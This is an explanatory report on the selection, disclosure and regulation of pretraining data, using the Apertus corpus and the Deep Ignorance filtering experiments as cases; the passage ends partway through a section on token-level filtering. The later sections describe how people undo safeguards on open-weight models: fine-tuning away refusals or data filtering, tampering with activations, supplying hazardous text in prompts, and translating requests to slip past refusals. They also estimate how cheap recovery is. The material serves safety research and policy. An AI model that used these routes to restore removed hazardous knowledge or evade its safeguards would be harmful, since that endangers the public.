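# Reporting and oversight of how pretraining data for foundation models is selected

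## Pretraining data and who can see how it was chosen

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and many that generate images or write code. European Union law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Before training starts, the developer decides which web pages, books, pictures and code to gather, what to throw out, and how many times to train on the rest. Some of these choices affect what the finished model can do and how it tends to behave. Outsiders know little about these choices, and several governments now require developers to document or publish some of them.

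### How a model learns from its data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the data used in it is called the corpus. Software splits the text of the corpus into tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. The corpora of current large models contain trillions of tokens. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) to make the token that did come next slightly more probable.

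The penalty for a prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right token. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05 in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.6, it is about 0.5. Training lowers the average penalty across the corpus, and the model learns whatever makes text easier to predict, including grammar, facts, and the attitudes and habits of the people who wrote the text.

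Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into something like an assistant, developers post-train it. They fine-tune the model on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as answers to mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. So even a full account of pretraining data covers only part of what shapes a current model.

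Curation means all the choices about what enters the corpus. Sourcing is the choice of where the data come from, such as a public crawl of the web, licensed archives or users' own conversations. Filtering uses a rule or a trained classifier to keep or drop each item. Deduplication removes repeated copies, which make a model more likely to memorise a passage word for word. Mixing sets the proportions in which training draws on each source. Developers may also add synthetic data, which is generated by an AI model.

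A list of sources omits the mixture, which determines how much each source counts in training. If training draws a share $w_i$ of its tokens from source $i$, and $L_i$ is the average penalty on that source, then training minimises $\sum_i w_i L_i$. Raising forum posts from 1% to 2% of the mixture doubles their weight in that sum, even if no posts are added to the corpus.

One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 57,000 years to read a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that human review of every item is not feasible at this scale. Most decisions about individual items are therefore left to automated filters, which can have unintended effects. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites an audit of C4, a web corpus, in which Dodge and colleagues found that filtering had disproportionately removed text associated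 with minority identities.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do when it has the choice. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but refuse nearly every request for one. Another may constantly flatter its users, which takes no special skill. The distinction matters for data because the remedies differ. A developer worried about a capability might keep the relevant knowledge out of the corpus, while one worried about a propensity has to examine what kinds of conduct the corpus contains and how often they appear.

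There is some evidence that pretraining data affects a model's propensities even after post-training. Islam and Zaman cite experiments by Minder and colleagues (2026) in which changes to pretraining still had effects after identical post-training, although the method also needed a later training step to bring them out. But the data does not fully determine what the model is like. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, observe that a developer can give more weight to under-represented views during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Knowing the data narrows down what a model might be like, but one still has to test the model.

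### Why data is a possible point of oversight

Most proposals for regulating the most capable models rely on controlling computing power or on testing finished models. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that both leave gaps. Once a data centre exists, outsiders cannot reliably monitor what its owner trains there, and tests come after training and can miss abilities nobody thought to look for. Developers choose data before there is a model to misuse or steal.

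Few organisations make these choices at the largest scale. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, reports that its team contacted 23 prominent developers in its search for companies to assess. The choices also leave records, at least in a well-run company, because a filter is a program and a mixture is a table of numbers. Carrying them out is expensive too. IBM told the index's team that it spent about $4 million of the $10 million cost of its Granite 3 8B model on data processing.

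The case has weaknesses, several of which Hausenloy and colleagues list themselves. Data is easy to copy and can be carried on a hard drive, whereas a large data centre is hard to hide. A developer can generate synthetic data privately, with no supplier who might notice. Some abilities and behaviours may not trace clearly to particular training examples, in which case even a perfect inventory would not have predicted them. These objections apply mainly to using data as a means of control and to catching a developer who is trying to hide something, and less to asking an established company to write down what it did.

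Outsiders have to ask the developer how pretraining data was chosen, because they cannot reliably infer it from the finished model. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a passage and never reproduce it, even under deliberate attempts at extraction, and can produce word for word a passage that was not in its corpus. Inference is harder still when sources overlap, since the same paragraph may appear on a hundred sites. Some facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, leave no trace in the model. Safety filtering is similarly hard to detect. If a model fails to explain how to make a toxin, the corpus may have been filtered or the model may have learned to refuse in post-training, and a few questions to the model will not show which.

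Being able to download a model's weights does not let outsiders see how its pretraining data was chosen. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 model releases, or groups of releases, against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. The 27 whose developers released the weights but little else met 5.2 criteria on average, compared with 16.1 for the 14 that came with substantial training code and data resources. Part of that gap arises because access to code and data both separates the two groups and counts toward the criteria. Only two of the 41 met the criterion on the mix of languages, and only three met the one on subject domains. Developers often disclosed less about newer releases. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the share of each, but its later reports have no equivalent breakdown. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that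 none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Large companies also disclose little about their training data. Wan and colleagues found that 13 companies scored an average of 15% on the index's five criteria for the properties of training data (size, languages, domains, outside access and whether others could replicate it). This was the lowest average for any topic. IBM alone scored 100%, and without it the average falls to about 8%. Scores for disclosing how companies acquired their data averaged 31%. IBM's score suggests that a commercial developer can disclose the properties of its data if it wants to, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, and the companies in the index that do so were generally more open. Other companies have reasons not to disclose their sources, since a detailed list may help competitors or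 the plaintiffs in a copyright suit.

### Datasheets and nutrition labels

Proposals for documenting datasets predate the current rules. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset carry a standard document, modeled on those for electronic components, recording why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it, and who maintains it. They wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while the answers could still change the work. Dataset nutrition labels, modeled on food packaging, aim to help people avoid incomplete or biased training data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public datasets, found that creators mostly filled in the sections on use and motivation and gave the least information on collection and processing, the parts closest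 to curation. Food labels have also proved hard to verify. Shen and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration found from random samples in 1994 that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the federal agencies in charge gave up trying to verify labels this way.

### Who receives a report, and what for

A developer can report to four audiences, and what it can sensibly tell each one differs. The public includes journalists and academic researchers, but also competitors and anyone considering a lawsuit, so public documents tend to be the least detailed. A regulator can receive information in confidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a growing consensus among experts for reporting safety information to trusted actors in government and industry. Confidential reporting is particularly useful for pretraining data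 because a public account of exactly which weapons-related documents a filter caught, and which it missed, could help people find those documents.

An auditor with access can examine the data instead of relying on the developer's description of them. Shen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of access: looking up whether a given document is in the corpus, seeing part of the corpus, and seeing all of it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose full access, with developers above some threshold required to disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor. They concede that governments would first have to build the expertise to evaluate that much data. The last audience is companies that build products on someone else's model, which need practical information, such as which languages the corpus covers well, but usually cannot change the corpus. EU law already provides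 for three of these audiences. According to the law firm Kennedys, providers must document the model for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), inform companies that integrate it, and publish a summary of the training content.

The most important audience for disclosure depends on its purpose. Copyright holders want to know whether a developer used their work, and on what terms. Privacy law gives individuals a similar interest in their personal data. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* reports that in 2026 the UK's data protection regulator examined ten large developers and concluded that they must explain better what data they use and where it comes from. Consumer information is meant to help people and businesses choose between products. Disclosure for safety is meant to show whether the corpus gave the model dangerous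 knowledge or bad tendencies, and what the developer did about it.

These purposes call for different disclosures. For a consumer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data, a short, true description may be enough. An author asking about one book needs to be able to look it up, and Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires such lookups for people checking on their own personal data. Someone assessing safety has little use for single titles and would want the rule a filter applied, the threshold at which it dropped a document, an estimate of what it missed, and any comparison of models trained with and without it. The reasons for these choices matter too. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that current disclosures give some idea of what a dataset contains but almost none of why its makers chose it, and that documentation written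 afterwards makes improvised decisions into a tidy story.

Most existing rules grew out of concerns about copyright, privacy and consumer information. Hausenloy and colleagues (2024) similarly observed that regulation, academic work and legal work had dealt mainly with privacy breaches, copyright infringement and discrimination. California's training data law, for example, reflects these origins by requiring developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. It also covers cleaning and processing, but a high-level summary is enough to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes transparency as a means to accountability that often needs separate verification to be effective. For safety, the problem starts with what developers have to disclose, since a developer could answer every question about copyright and personal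 data accurately without saying whether it filtered out instructions for making a pathogen.

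## The choices made in building one open corpus: Apertus

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus, a family of open language models. They released the weights and the scripts that rebuild the training data, so outsiders can follow nearly every choice they made. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. For the second version, released in July 2026, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes 17 trillion tokens of text, new image and audio data, and nearly the same filters, though the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* grades that summary only C and C+. The rest of this section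 covers the first version unless it says otherwise.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it and undo the safety behaviour added in post-training, so the Apertus developers tried to keep some problems out of the corpus. Large companies may make different choices, but any developer that trains on web text has to settle most of the same questions.

### Sources and text extraction

Nearly all the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Apertus team started from datasets that others had extracted from it. For English, it used FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ and DCLM-Edu, three overlapping selections of pages that score well on quality. For other languages, it used FineWeb2, which holds about 5 billion documents from almost 100 crawls between 2013 and April 2024. The team also added computer code under permissive licences, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and translated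 proceedings of the European Parliament.

So other people made many of the decisions that shape Apertus. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) first dropped every page whose address was on a blocklist of adult sites. This should reduce the sexual material a model learns from, but it also removes any useful article on a listed site. They then used a program called trafilatura to extract the readable text from each page's code. If the program misses a table of drug doses or a warning in a side box, the model is not trained on it.

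Penedo and colleagues tested their later steps by training pairs of small models (about 1.5 billion parameters) that differed only in whether their training data had gone through the step being tested. They compared the models on 84 benchmarks in nine languages, covering reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense. "Better data" in this pipeline therefore means data that raises scores in these four categories, none of which concerns safety.

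### Website opt-outs

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of the site's pages. Common Crawl obeys these files when it visits a site. But if a newspaper started to block AI crawlers in 2024, its pages crawled in 2016 are still in Common Crawl's archive and in the ordinary version of FineWeb.

The Apertus team applied the opt-outs retroactively. It ranked web domains by how much text they contributed, took the top million for English and the top million for other languages, and downloaded each reachable robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If a file blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the team removed the blocked content from every crawl back to 2013. Sites with no reachable file stayed in the data. The rule cut FineWeb-Edu by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion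 tokens, and FineWeb2 by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion.

This filter exists to respect consent, but it could also affect how reliable a model is on health. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, found that the sites losing the most pages were mainly in news, science and technology, and health. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with and without the opted-out pages. Average scores on ten general benchmarks were essentially the same, at 42.5% with those pages and 42.8% without. The model trained without them did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead it. When Fan and colleagues put the medical sites back late in training, the model's medical knowledge improved. These models are small, and a larger one trained on far more text might learn some of the missing information from other pages.

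Removing a site from the corpus also does not remove every copy of its text. Fan and colleagues found that removal only reduced the share of documents with a 50-token run matching nytimes.com from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites republish the articles. Opt-out lists go out of date. The Swiss National AI Institute reused the January 2025 list for Apertus 1.5, whose data runs to April 2026, so a site that began blocking AI crawlers in between would not have had its older pages removed.

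### Identifying the language

A small classifier assigns each page a likely language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the original, English-only FineWeb, pages had to score at least 0.65 for English, and about 40% of the documents did. A page written by English speakers could fall below that threshold if it used strong dialect or mixed languages.

FineWeb2 began with the other 60%. Penedo and colleagues found that one threshold did not suit every language, because the classifier is less sure of a language that has a close relative. They set each threshold from the scores themselves:

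$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ m - \sigma\}\}$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the median and standard deviation of the confidence for pages labelled as that language. A language with a median of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.12 has a threshold of 0.86. With a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the subtraction gives 0.2, which the formula raises to the minimum of 0.3.

The best threshold varied widely between languages. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili did best at around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. This matters for safety because developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, and people can sometimes get past a model's refusals by translating a harmful request. A model's behaviour is hard to predict in a language where it has little training text and some of that text is mislabelled.

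### Removing duplicates, and putting some back

Copies of an article often differ slightly from site to site, so a search for exact copies misses most of the repetition. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that reduces the overlapping five-word sequences in a document to a set of short numerical fingerprints. They arranged the fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints matched in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction $s$ of their five-word sequences, the chance that the method pairs them is

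$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

That is about 5% when $s$ is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and over 99.9% when it is 0.9. Penedo and colleagues kept one document from each cluster of duplicates and recorded the cluster's size.

They then used those counts to put some copies back, a step they call rehydration. Pages that appear on many sites can be worth repeating in training if they are also good, and models trained on the rehydrated data scored higher. Apertus took much of its non-English text from a version of FineWeb2 with up to eight copies of each such page. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that about 68% of the high-quality European portion consisted of duplicates. A developer could truthfully report that it had deduplicated a corpus like this one and still mislead readers about how many duplicates it contained.

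Models are more likely to memorise duplicated text, and the Apertus team addressed this mostly through the training method. The technique, called Goldfish loss, skips about one token in 50 when scoring the model's predictions, so the model isn't trained to predict those tokens. It uses the preceding 50 tokens to determine whether to skip a token, so it skips the same ones each time a passage appears. To test this, the team planted passages from public-domain books in the training data, up to 128 times each. On average, the finished models reproduced them no better than passages that weren't in the training data.

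The model still largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages because of near-duplicates. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear all over the web in slightly different layouts. An extra line break changes which tokens the program skips, so a token skipped in one copy is exposed in another.

### Quality classifiers

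Even after deduplication, much of the web is menus, adverts and spam. Curators remove some of this with simple rules based on, for example, how often a page repeats its words or how many of its lines end in punctuation. They then rank what remains with a quality classifier.

Building a quality classifier starts with labelled examples. People or an AI model grade a sample of pages, or curators pick out a set of pages they consider good. Software then converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small network learns to predict the label from those numbers. Once trained, the network can score billions of pages with little compute, and curators discard every page that scores below a cut-off they choose. For FineWeb-Edu, the labels measured educational value and came from Meta's Llama 3 70B, so one AI model's ratings helped determine what another was trained on.

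Six invented pages show what happens when the cut-off moves:

| Page | Score | Cut-off of 2 | Cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School lesson on fractions | 4.1 | kept | kept |
| Encyclopaedia entry on vaccines | 3.6 | kept | kept |
| Clinic's leaflet on what to do after an overdose | 2.8 | kept | dropped |
| Refugee's blog post about an asylum interview | 2.2 | kept | dropped |
| Fans' chat about a football match | 1.3 | dropped | dropped |
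| Advert for shoes | 0.4 | dropped | dropped |

Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 removes the leaflet and the blog post because they look less like teaching material, which is all this score measures, not because they are badly written or untrue. The real effect is larger than in the example. FineWeb-Edu has about 4.8 trillion tokens with a cut-off of 2 and 1.2 trillion with a cut-off of 3, so one step removes three-quarters of the text. Apertus trained on the larger version first and the smaller one later. A high cut-off probably makes a model better at exams, but it also leaves fewer ordinary accounts of people's lives, from which a model might learn how people treat each other.

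For other languages, the team kept a fixed share of the pages, at first the best 33% and later the best 10%. It could do this only for 20 languages with plenty of text. For the rest, including Korean, Hindi and Ukrainian, it kept a random 33% and later a random 10%, to preserve the balance between languages. In those languages, the selection therefore ignored any differences in quality among pages that had passed the earlier filters.

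### Toxic text and personal data

The toxicity filter works in the same way, with different labels. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained classifiers for nine languages on text that others had graded for four kinds of bias (race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability) and for violence or abuse. They counted text as toxic if it scored above zero in any of these five categories, so the classifiers learned from both mild and extreme cases. They then removed the 5% of documents in each language that the classifiers scored as most toxic.

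A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it doesn't adjust for how much of the text is toxic. In a language with a million documents, the rule removes 50,000. If 10,000 documents are toxic and the classifier ranks them all as the most toxic, the rule also removes 40,000 harmless ones. If 100,000 are toxic, at least 50,000 toxic documents remain.

The toxicity filter also skipped much of the corpus. The team trained no classifier for Russian, the largest language in FineWeb2, or for Japanese or Arabic. Going by the dataset's published language counts, about 47% of FineWeb2's documents are in languages without a classifier. The team also exempted code, mathematics, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, reasoning that their narrow subject or educational filter had already cleaned them. FineWeb-Edu supplied all the English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of the 70-billion-parameter model's training,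 and DCLM-Edu supplied all of it for the last 3 trillion. The only English web text that went through the toxicity filter was therefore from FineWeb-HQ, which was used in the middle of training. The Swiss National AI Institute writes in its summary for Apertus 1.5 that it removes toxic documents before training, but does not mention these exemptions.

Toxicity filters can remove text by or about minorities, as an audit found in the C4 corpus, which was filtered with a public list of obscene words. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus's data for the words on that list and found about 660 million matches in English. The three most common were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", so a filter that dropped every match would delete a great deal of health advice and writing about abuse. A classifier can do better because it takes in the whole document. But a classifier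 trained to detect bias may confuse a person's account of the racism they have faced with racist text, because the two share many words. The Apertus team published its classifiers, so researchers can measure how often this happens.

It is hard to say how much the filter changed the models. On a test of how often a model produces toxic text, both Apertus chat models scored 0.2, and the seven open-weight models in the comparison scored between 0.0 and 0.5. At recognising subtly toxic statements, the larger Apertus model scored 70% and the open-weight models 84% to 87%. Training on less toxic text may well make a model worse at recognising it, but these models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it did. None of the filters targets dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, which would need a separate filter.

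To remove personal data, the team used search patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. This makes a model less likely to repeat someone's contact details. The searches leave in names and home addresses, which do not fit such simple patterns. The team did not apply the patterns to code and mathematics, where they produce too many false matches.

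### The mixture, and how it changed during training

Apertus did not train on one fixed mixture. The larger model went through five stages:

| Stage | Tokens | English web text | Other languages | Code and maths, share of available data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 trillion | FineWeb-Edu, cut-off 2 | best or random 33% | 3% |
| 2 | 4 trillion | FineWeb-HQ; FineWeb-Edu, cut-off 3 | best or random 33% | 3% |
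| 3 | 3 trillion | as in stage 2 | best or random 33% | 6% |
| 4 | 1.5 trillion | DCLM-Edu | best or random 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.5 trillion | DCLM-Edu | best or random 10% | 11% |

The last column is the published size of each dataset divided by the total for its stage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that training did not necessarily use every available token, so the proportions the model saw may differ somewhat. The smaller model skipped stage 2 and stayed in stage 1 until 7 trillion tokens, so a single description of "the Apertus corpus" would be slightly wrong for at least one of the two models.

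To choose between mixtures, the team took a partly trained model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on 100 billion more tokens, typically 70% from the stage 1 mixture and 30% from a candidate dataset. Adding DCLM-Edu gave the best average benchmark score, 45.4% against 44.7% for the unchanged mixture. Gains this small are normal in such work, and developers use them to choose the data for trillions of tokens of training. A mixture that scores half a point higher could also change how the model tends to behave, which the benchmark scores would not show.

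Developers often save their best data for the end, when the training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. In stage 5 the Apertus team added Wikipedia, translations, and three copies of a dataset containing about a billion tokens of instructions and worked tasks. Developers usually use instructions and worked tasks in post-training, so anyone writing a rule for only pretraining data, or only post-training data, has to decide whether it covers them. The team then trained the model on a further 225 billion tokens with many long documents, including public-domain books, to help it handle long texts.

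The order of the training data may have lasting effects, though the evidence is thin. Among the planted passages that the models memorised best, they retained those from the first 9 trillion tokens better than those from the next 3 trillion. But the two sets contained different passages, and the earlier ones may have been easier to memorise.

### Synthetic data

The first Apertus corpus contained a small amount of synthetic text. An AI model generated some of the instructions in stage 5. The team also planted a few synthetic documents, including false statements about Pokémon and invented personal details, to study whether false facts survive post-training and how much a model memorises. It chose harmless subjects and published the documents. Without that disclosure, an outsider who found them would have had trouble telling the experiment from an attack.

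For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute ticked "yes" when asked whether it had created synthetic data for training, but gave no amount or purpose in that part of the form. Both would matter for safety, because a model trained on another model's writing can pick up the other model's errors and habits.

### The records a pipeline leaves

A company that keeps its corpus secret is likely to have most of the files that these steps produce. A regulator could ask for:

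- The list of datasets, with versions, licences and crawl dates. Ai2's *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models* includes Croissant, a standard format that lets software read such descriptions.
- The opt-out records. For Apertus, the data-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts the saved robots.txt files, lists of blocked domains, and tags that mark whether documents comply.
- The blocklists, the code for extracting text, and the language threshold for each language.
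- The size of each cluster of duplicates, and how many copies the developer put back.
- For each classifier, the labelled examples, the trained classifier, the spread of scores, the cut-off, and any datasets the developer exempted.
- The number of documents and tokens before and after each step, by language.
- A sample of what each filter removed, if the developer kept one. This is the most direct way to check for harm to minorities.
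- The mixture for each stage and each model, with the tokens actually used and their order.
- The results of the small experiments behind these choices, including the options the developer rejected.
- Any synthetic or planted documents, with the model and instructions that produced them.
- Copies of the model saved during training, and any search index of the corpus. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built theirs with less than 0.1% of the computing power that went into training Apertus.

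## Removing dangerous knowledge before training: the Deep Ignorance experiments

None of the filters used for Apertus targets dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that does and trained models with and without it. They worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They wanted to know whether a model trained without text on hazardous biology would still lack that knowledge if people downloaded and retrained it.

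Removing dangerous knowledge before training matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, and can patch or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that people who download the weights can switch off any such screening, and that the developer cannot recall their copies. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, explains the intuition that a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

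### How the filter worked

The team used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that it could test openly. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons-relevant work but fairly harmless in itself. It comes with 24,453 scientific documents on the same subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model extract key terms from those documents to make a blocklist. A program then searched every document in the corpus for the terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. Harmless documents may also contain blocklisted terms, as when a leaflet on covering your mouth when you cough mentions pathogens, so the second stage used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that could let harmless documents back in.

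The team trained each model from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific and instructional text than the rest. The main comparison was between three models:

| Model | First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | nothing removed | nothing removed |
| Weak filter | blocklist only, 8.42% of documents removed | blocklist and classifier, 4.96% removed |
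| Strong filter | blocklist only, 8.42% removed | blocklist only, 9.36% removed |

The team used the classifier to decide what to drop only for the last 50 billion tokens of one model's training data. Everywhere else, it dropped every document that the blocklist flagged. It chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the results mainly show the effects of a broad, imprecise filter. To maintain the amount of science in the weakly filtered model's last stage, the team replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that had passed the classifier.

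Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used for training. The whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

WMDP-Bio has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%, but a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. The other, a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, hid the options from the model and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

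On the cloze test, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with a post-training method called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing while ordinary text does not. Filtering had only minor effects on general knowledge, school and college biology, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension.

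These tests measure factual recall, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The models also had no instruction training, so nobody could have used them as assistants. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public test, which left money for more filtering experiments but made all the models weaker than others of their size.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

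Tamper resistance is how much work it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the WMDP-Bio documents. Each run went through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times per model, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice adjusting a small set of added parameters.

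The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This matters because businesses routinely fine-tune open models for their own purposes. Filtering did worse against one attack, which tampered directly with the model's internal activity and raised its multiple-choice scores. The attack failed on the cloze test, so the team suspects it mostly made the model better at taking multiple-choice tests.

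The difference probably arises because post-training changes a model's behaviour but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact, so a little fine-tuning undoes the change. A filtered model has much less knowledge of the subject to recover, so the attacker has to teach it. Results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) fit this explanation. When models were fine-tuned on medical text, the error of a model that had "unlearned" medicine after training dropped almost at once, while the error of filtered models fell more gradually.

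But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens used in the model's pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take the result to mean that this amount of training restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run would cost under $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting these documents may be the real obstacle, since WMDP and its data cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues (an overlapping team) still say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

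Later experiments found filtering easier to undo:

| Study | Largest model | What the filter removed | Sign of recovery | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | hazardous biology | answers to test questions | resisted for up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, trained on proteins | viral proteins | predicting viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |
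| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | medicine | predicting medical papers | about 100,000 tokens |

The last row comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. The gap between 100,000 and 305 million tokens probably comes largely from how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only had to match an unfiltered model, trained on educational web pages, at predicting medical papers. A model can get partway there by learning how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine. Answering factual questions is harder. To interpret a claim that a filter is "tamper-resistant", readers therefore need to know what the attacker was trying to recover.

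Glarou and Jaggi also tried to improve on filtering. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to predict some of the removed medical text worse. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to recover, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That is still a small amount of text for an attacker to find.

### Dangerous information supplied in the prompt

The main limit O'Brien and colleagues found is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. For each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, they had an AI model write a question that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could still read and reason about a scientific text even though they lacked certain facts.

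Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract, so circuit breaking complements data filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

This limit becomes more serious as models get better at searching the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. That is a fair reply for a single fact on one page, but it's less convincing when the hard part is knowing what to look for or combining many sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field is worse at searching for information about it than one that has that knowledge. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has written that he worries companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and that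 even aggressive filtering won't hold up as models improve.

The team also had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the false versions into the last stage of training. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models more familiar with its concepts, which helped them guess.

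### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops each document whole. If one paragraph of a long article on farming deals with a disease, the filter must either drop the material on farming or keep the paragraph on the disease. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any truly dangerous ability, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field.

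They tried two versions. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but ignores its predictions of them during training, so the model is not directly trained to produce them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it. Removal takes out more but leaves gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford first had to label the tokens. They used a tool that breaks the internal activity of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a token already labelled. The second rule picks up whole phrases, such as an instruction to insert a catheter, in which the words around the technical term also matter. They then trained a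 much smaller classifier on these labels to process the full corpus.

To compare the filters, they used a "compute slowdown". If $C$ is the computing power that went into a filtered model, and $C_0$ is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well, the slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

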